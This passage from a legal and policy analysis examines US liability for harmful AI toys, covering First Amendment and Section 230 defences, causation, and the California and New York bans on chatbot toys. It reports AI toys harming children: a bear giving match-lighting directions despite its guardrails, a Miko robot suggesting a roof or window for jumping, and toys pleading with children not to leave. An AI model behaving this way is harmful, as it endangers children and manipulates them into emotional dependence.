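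Full First Amendment protection for what a toy says would defeat most compensation claims. The main exception is incitement, which covers speech that is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. This exception is unlikely to apply to toys, because a toy maker rarely wants a child to get hurt, and a six-year-old who lights a match is usually not breaking the law.

The free speech objection is serious, but it goes too far if it covers every harmful word that comes with a product. Companies have long had to pay for injuries caused by dangerous instructions, such as a leaflet that tells buyers to set up a ladder the wrong way. Courts have also held publishers of aeronautical charts liable for the information they printed. A court therefore has to decide whether a toy's reply is more like a leaflet or a story, and three arguments could help the injured child.

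### Whether a machine's words have a speaker

Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, argues that chatbot output is not protected speech because it lacks the human intention that expression requires. This argument fits the bear's directions for lighting a match quite well, because nobody at the toy company wrote them and the company had tried to prevent them. If the company defended the directions as its own message, it would have to explain why its guardrails were supposed to block them.

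But the argument is too simple to cover everything a toy says. A company that instructs a toy bear to be kind, tell stories about the sea and avoid politics has made expressive choices, even though software composes the sentences. Listeners also have rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the worry that, without free speech protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech and that the only real question is who is speaking.

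Courts could protect the public from government control of chatbots' opinions and still allow compensation when a toy gives small children dangerous instructions. That would be more sensible than treating all AI output as speech or none of it as speech.

### Rules about a toy's design

A legislature or court could also regulate how a toy works without favouring any opinion. It could require a parental off switch, a limit on daily use or a memory that clears after ten exchanges. These rules would apply equally to a toy bear that talks about dinosaurs and one that talks about religion. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) similarly describes *Garcia* as a case about defaults, feedback loops and missing safeguards.

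However, a rule can be neutral about opinions and still depend on subject matter, as a ban on explaining how to light matches would. American courts normally examine such rules very strictly. A claim that the bear needed a better filter has the same problem, because a jury can't judge the filter without deciding which replies it should have blocked.

The design argument is therefore most useful against emotional dependence, where the complaint may concern features such as a pleading voice or rewards for daily play. Courts disagree even there. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois case about the game platform Roblox, the judge reasoned that "addictive" seemed to be another way of saying "engaging". A toy maker would surely cite that reasoning, but the family could reply that a bear that begs a child not to leave does more than entertain.

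### Children as a special audience

The law gives children less access than adults to some kinds of speech. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed states to forbid the sale of sexual material to minors even when adults had a right to buy it. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their users' ages. That ruling weakens Goldman's argument that the government may never require an online age check. A toy maker would therefore find it hard to defend, on free speech grounds, a toy that talks to a five-year-old in sexually explicit terms.

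The Supreme Court has treated violence differently. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court refused to create a new exception to First Amendment protection for violent speech to children, and pointed out that children's stories already contain violence, such as Hansel and Gretel killing their captor by baking her in an oven. It was also unconvinced by the evidence that violent games harm children.

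Pixie-Paw's maker could cite *Brown* to defend its cat's accounts of massacres. The family could answer that California's law covered everyone under 18, while this toy was for children as young as three, and that parents who bought a game knew roughly what was in it. These differences are real, but no court has said that they are enough to defeat that defense.

Regulating dangerous advice is probably easier to defend than regulating any other dialogue hazard except sexual content. Even under the strictest review, a government may restrict speech if the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing burns to small children is such an interest, and a rule against teaching them to light matches leaves a toy free to talk about nearly everything else.

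### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) shields online services from liability for what other people post. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

Section 230 does not seem to protect a company from claims over its language model's replies, because the company's own software composes them. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. This is not a settled rule, and *Garcia* offers little support for it, because the defendants relied on the First Amendment and Conway's order did not address Section 230.

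Because control is divided, toy makers have an argument that a company like OpenAI lacks. A maker could say that the model's supplier is the "other" provider and that the bear merely passes on the model's words. But the maker usually writes the bear's instructions and filters its answers, so it is at least partly responsible for developing those answers. The argument would be stronger if the bear had read out a passage from someone else's website. Even then, a family could base its claim on the missing filter rather than the passage, and some courts have allowed similar design claims against social media companies.

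The two defences are also in tension, because the more firmly a company claims a reply as its own protected expression, the harder it is to argue that the information came from someone else. Goldman suggests that defendants may emphasise their users' right to listen partly to avoid stating who is speaking.

### Proving the cause, and harm without physical injury

Even if the burned child's family overcame every free speech argument, it would still have to prove that the child would probably not have lit the match without the bear's directions. As in the EU, the most important evidence would be a log of the conversation. American courts have few presumptions like the PLD's for complex technology, but they give both sides broad rights to demand documents before trial.

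In the United States, unlike under the PLD, the parents' carelessness with the matches may reduce what the company owes the child. In Florida, a jury can divide fault by percentages, and each company generally pays only its own share. In California, a company that is partly at fault can owe all the medical costs but only its share of the compensation for pain.

Causation can also defeat a failure-to-warn claim. Conway noted that under Florida law, the claim fails if the buyer did not read the label or already knew the risk. Parents who had read about PIRG's tests and bought the bear anyway could lose this claim, but they could still argue that the bear's design was defective.

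The seven-year-old who developed an anxiety disorder after eight months of the bear's pleading would have a much weaker case. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many factors influence a suicide, and the same is true of childhood anxiety.

The type of harm also limits claims. The traditional American rule on strict liability covers physical harm to people or their property. With some exceptions, Florida allows compensation for negligently caused distress only if it follows a physical impact. California sometimes allows compensation for serious distress alone if the company breached a duty it owed directly to the victim. *Garcia* did not test these limits because it concerned a death.

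A child in Florida might therefore get no compensation for a diagnosed disorder that counts as damage throughout the EU. The coordinated cases in San Francisco could clarify California law on this point, since some plaintiffs claim psychological harm. Ordinary nightmares after a frightening story would probably not qualify for compensation in either state.

### Bills that would treat AI as a product

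Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would classify them as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for design defects and failure to warn. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress, so it would help a child who was made anxious as well as one who was burned. Like the bills on AI toys, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

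The bill would impose broader liability on a system's developer than on a company that deploys it, which would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A toy maker and its model supplier would probably argue over whether the bear's instructions and filters count as a substantial modification. The bill could not override the First Amendment, so a court could accept that the bear's software is a product and still refuse to hold the company liable for a particular story.

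An earlier Senate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023, would have removed that immunity for legal claims involving generative AI, but it did not pass.

California has changed its law in narrower ways, without defining AI as a product. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has prevented companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The toy maker could still deny that its bear was defective or caused the burn. Another California law, Senate Bill 243, sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A bear that remembers a child and keeps up a friendship from day to day may well count as a companion chatbot.

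## Banning the sale of AI toys

A ban on selling AI toys avoids most of the difficulties that lawsuits, recalls and safety testing face, because it depends mainly on what a toy contains. A family that sues over a harmful reply has to prove what the toy said, why the toy was defective and how its words caused the injury. An authority that wants a recall has similar problems, and laboratories have no agreed way to test a conversation. An inspector who finds a banned kind of chatbot in a toy doesn't have to estimate how often the chatbot explains how to strike a match, or decide whether a frightening story damages a child's health.

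California enacted a temporary ban in September 2026, and New York followed in November. Neither ban clearly covers every AI toy, because lawmakers borrowed their definitions from earlier laws on companion chatbots, which focus on a chatbot's emotional relationship with its user. An inspector may therefore still have to talk to a toy to find out whether the ban applies.

### California's SB 867

State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2026 as a four-year pause on AI toys for children under 12, according to Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026). Lawmakers raised the age limit to 18 and then cut it to 16. The final bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law applies from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031.

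The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, "including by" seeming human and keeping up a relationship "across multiple interactions".

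A toy bear that plays a recorded phrase when a child presses its paw is not a companion chatbot. But the definition might include a bear whose language model only chooses among approved lines, because its choices adapt to what the child says. SB 867 could therefore ban one of the easiest designs to test, even if someone had checked every line.

The law excludes bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes. It also excludes a bot in a video game if the bot can discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A video game must use either its own screen or a television or computer monitor, so a toy with no screen can't use this exclusion, even if it talks about only one subject, such as dinosaurs.

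The last exclusion covers stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, provided they do not sustain a relationship with the user or produce output likely to cause an emotional response. An ordinary smart speaker in a child's bedroom should qualify, but one with fur, a face and instructions to comfort the child probably would not.

SB 867 sets no fine. It relies on the lawsuits that California already allows over companion chatbots, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), a person can sue only if the violation caused them "injury in fact", and can also seek a court order and legal fees.

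The injury requirement brings back some of the burden of proof, but much less than in a product liability case, because the family would not have to show that the toy was defective. Parents who paid $120 for a panda that the shop could not legally sell might argue that the lost money was an injury, as California courts have accepted in other consumer cases. A campaign group that had lost nothing would find it harder to sue.

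### New York's ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the holiday shopping season, and expires five years later.

The bill went through several versions, and some descriptions of the law rely on an old one. Hochul signed S. 9408-A and its Assembly counterpart, A. 11144-B, which have the same operative text. The governor's announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), gives these numbers, as does a Toy Association notice carried by Targeted News Service.

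New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits making, exchanging, distributing, selling or holding for sale a "chatbot toy" in the state. It defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with" it. The definition of "children's toy" comes from a federal law on chemicals in toys and covers toys for children aged 12 or younger.

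The definition of "AI companion" comes from a state law on chatbots, set out in New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). The system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier interactions and the user's preferences
- asking unprompted questions about emotions
- keeping up an ongoing conversation about personal matters.

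The word "and" joins these features, so on a literal reading a toy that lacks one of them is not banned.

New York's attorney general enforces the ban and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The attorney general must satisfy a court that a company broke the ban, but does not have to prove that anyone was injured. The court can also stop sales before a full trial. Such a case is far easier to make than one before the CPSC, which would have to prove a defect and a substantial risk of injury. But the ban gives families no express right to sue.

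A late change to the wording may make the ban harder to enforce against shops. The New York State Senate's first print of *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would have let the attorney general sue any person or business that broke the ban. The ban still applies to everyone, but the section on the attorney general's powers now mentions only an "operator", a business that operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. A shop could argue that it only sells the toy, while the toy maker provides the companion. A court might well reject this, since a shop that sells the toy also supplies the companion inside it. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the law applies to both online and physical shops.

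### Four products under the two definitions

No court has interpreted either ban, so the results below are the most likely readings of the texts.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Plush toy that remembers the child | Almost certainly banned | Banned if it also asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal conversation |
| Plush toy that forgets each session | Unclear | Probably allowed |
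| Phone app used with an ordinary doll | Probably allowed, unless a company sells them as one product | Probably allowed, unless a company has integrated the two |
| Robot labelled for adults | Banned if its design or marketing is for children under 16 | Banned if it is really for children aged 12 or under |

The plush toy with a memory is the kind of product both legislatures had in mind. In New York, though, its maker could argue that the toy remembers a child's favourite dinosaur but never brings up feelings. To rebut this, the attorney general would need the maker's instructions to the model or examples of conversations. A few examples might be enough, because the question is whether the maker designed the toy to bring up feelings, not how often children are harmed.

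The plush toy that forgets each session probably falls outside New York's definition, which requires the system to retain information about earlier interactions. California's definition is less clear. The toy's maker could argue that a toy with no memory can't sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", but the word "including" suggests that sustaining a relationship is only one way to meet a child's social needs. The exclusion for speakers supports this broader reading, because lawmakers would have had little need to exclude speakers that form no relationship if the definition already left them out.

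An ordinary doll contains no chatbot, and a phone app is not a physical toy, so probably neither ban applies when a child props a phone beside a doll and lets an app speak for it. That could change if one company sold the doll and app together. My Friend Cayla, the doll that Germany banned in 2017, spoke through a phone app. New York's phrase "integrated with" would fit a modern version of it well. California's word "includes" fits less well, though a court might treat the doll and app as one product.

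Labelling an AI toy as not for children should not be enough to exempt it from either state's ban. An earlier version of SB 867, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), covered toys "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children. The final version covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children's play, which makes it harder for a company to rely on its stated intention. The federal definition that New York borrowed also depends on more than the maker's label, as does the CPSC's test for children's products. A plush rabbit labelled 18+ but photographed with a toddler would probably be banned in both states. A desk robot that a company really designs and sells for office workers would be legal in both, even if a worker's child plays with it. A robot for 14-year-olds could be illegal in California but legal in New York.

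Both bans also concentrate on the sale, which is a poor fit for toys that can change afterwards. A company could sell a bear with recorded phrases and add a chatbot through a software update a month later. A court might see this as a trick to avoid the ban, particularly if the company had advertised the update, but neither text mentions updates. Families may keep the toys they already have, as *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026) points out. Neither ban requires companies to warn owners or offer refunds.

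### The hazard New York's laws may miss

New York has a second law that will affect AI toys. The state enacted restrictions on chatbot behaviour with children on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), S. 9051-B, covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, including by sound. A toy could easily qualify even if it keeps no memory between sessions.

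From January 2027 this law bars chatbots from using several features with minors, including flattery, sexually explicit output and unprompted questions about emotions. It also limits the use of personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session. A toy that complies will probably fall outside the toy ban as well, because the ban covers only toys that ask such unprompted questions. New York might therefore still allow the sale of AI toys that don't ask these questions and make only limited use of what a child told them before.

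That result would be reasonable if emotional dependence were the only concern, but the same bear could still tell a child how to light a match. The October law covers output that promotes or facilitates self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse, and an accident with matches is none of these. Yet one of the governor's office's reasons for the ban was a toy that told children where to find matches, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

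California's broader definition is more likely to keep such a bear off the market, but the case for banning it would still depend on its capacity for companionship, not on its dangerous advice.

### Whether a pause will produce standards

Supporters of both bans say lawmakers need time. Ted Lempert of Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 867, says in the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the bill gives California "time to get safety standards right". In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes similarly argued that experts should study the toys before more children use them.

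The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a test in which a tester told a Miko robot that they liked jumping from high things. The robot suggested places including a roof and a window, and added a reminder to be safe. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but it supports the argument for a moratorium. Nobody knows the injury rate, the benefits for small children are unproven, and children would probably lose little by playing with ordinary toys for a few years.

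The Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes the ban. It argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when the ban expires, and may then have less help from an industry that has stopped investing. It also objects that SB 867 treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with none, so makers have no reason to compete on safety.

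The objection about careful makers is strong. PIRG found large differences between the toys it tested, and Kumma improved within a year while its maker was still in business and under pressure. A state ban removes the reward for making toys safer in that state, although a company that sells elsewhere still has reasons to do so. Neither ban has an exception for research, so a California university that built an AI toy to study its safety might technically break the law.

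Other parts of the objection are weaker. The Reason Foundation wants California to keep identifying hazards and setting standards for them, but no such standard yet exists for a toy's speech. It also warns that foreign companies will keep building AI toys regardless, but they can't legally sell them in California. Finally, it feared that an earlier version, which applied to children under 18, would include tutoring tools. The final law covers only physical products for play by children under 16, which partly answers that concern.

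Whether the pause does more than postpone the question depends on how people use the time, and neither law funds or orders any work on standards. SB 867 appropriates no money, names no agency to write standards and requires no report. The first version of New York's bill would have ordered four state offices to report within four years on matters such as emotional dependency, parental controls and dangerous replies, but the enacted version dropped the study. Gounardes's press release of June 2026 still described the study, although it cited the version without it. The enacted law lets officials make rules to implement the ban but does not direct them to write a safety standard for toys that might return to sale.

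The supporters' case therefore relies on work that neither law guarantees. The Toy Association, which opposes moratoriums and prefers a study, is developing voluntary guidelines with its members. These could be a useful first draft, but the industry wants the bans to end, so it has an interest in an easy test. Europe may provide better material, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for toys apply from August 2028. That is more than two years before California's ban expires, so notified bodies may have some experience of testing conversations before the ban ends.

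### Legal challenges and federal pre-emption

No lawsuit against either ban is known as of early December 2026. In late November, The Dispute Index listed a possible challenge to New York's ban as an open question. A toy company that sued would probably argue that a ban violates free speech. It could also argue that California's phrase about "social needs" is too vague for a company to know which toys are illegal.

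The argument that a ban interferes with interstate trade looks less promising. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of them. A state could probably likewise ban the sale of AI toys made elsewhere.

Pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is also a weak basis for challenging the bans at present. The Consumer Product Safety Act blocks a state safety requirement that differs from a federal standard covering the same risk of injury. The federal toy standard doesn't cover what a toy says, so the bans don't seem to conflict with any federal requirement. The CPSC's position that it has no authority over psychological harm makes a conflict over emotional dependence even less likely. If ASTM added a mandatory requirement about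 dangerous advice, toy makers would have a better argument, but only for that risk.

Congress could still override state AI laws. New York Law Journal (2025) reports that President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 11 December 2025, amid a dispute with the states over who should regulate it. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order's plan for federal legislation exempted state child-safety laws, and the White House framework of March 2026 also left states able to address local concerns. A state ban on AI toys fits the child-safety exemption well, but whether it survived would depend on the wording of the federal statute. Congress is not known to have passed one.

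### Laws in other states

A Maryland bill that would have regulated AI toys instead of banning them died in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten states that had enacted broader laws on companion chatbots or similar AI by June, including Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington.

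Some of these laws could apply to toys. Oregon's law restricts chatbots from simulating emotional dependence and bans rewards for continued use, which could affect a robot that gives children gems for playing every day. Washington's law restricts techniques that encourage emotional attachment or isolate a user from family. It also requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI, though a three-year-old may not understand what that means.

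Unlike the bans, these laws leave AI toys on sale and give makers a reason to improve them. But enforcing them takes more evidence about what a toy says than enforcing a ban. Their lists of restricted behaviour also focus mainly on self-harm, sexual content and emotional manipulation, so a toy that tells a child where the kitchen knives are might comply with all of them.
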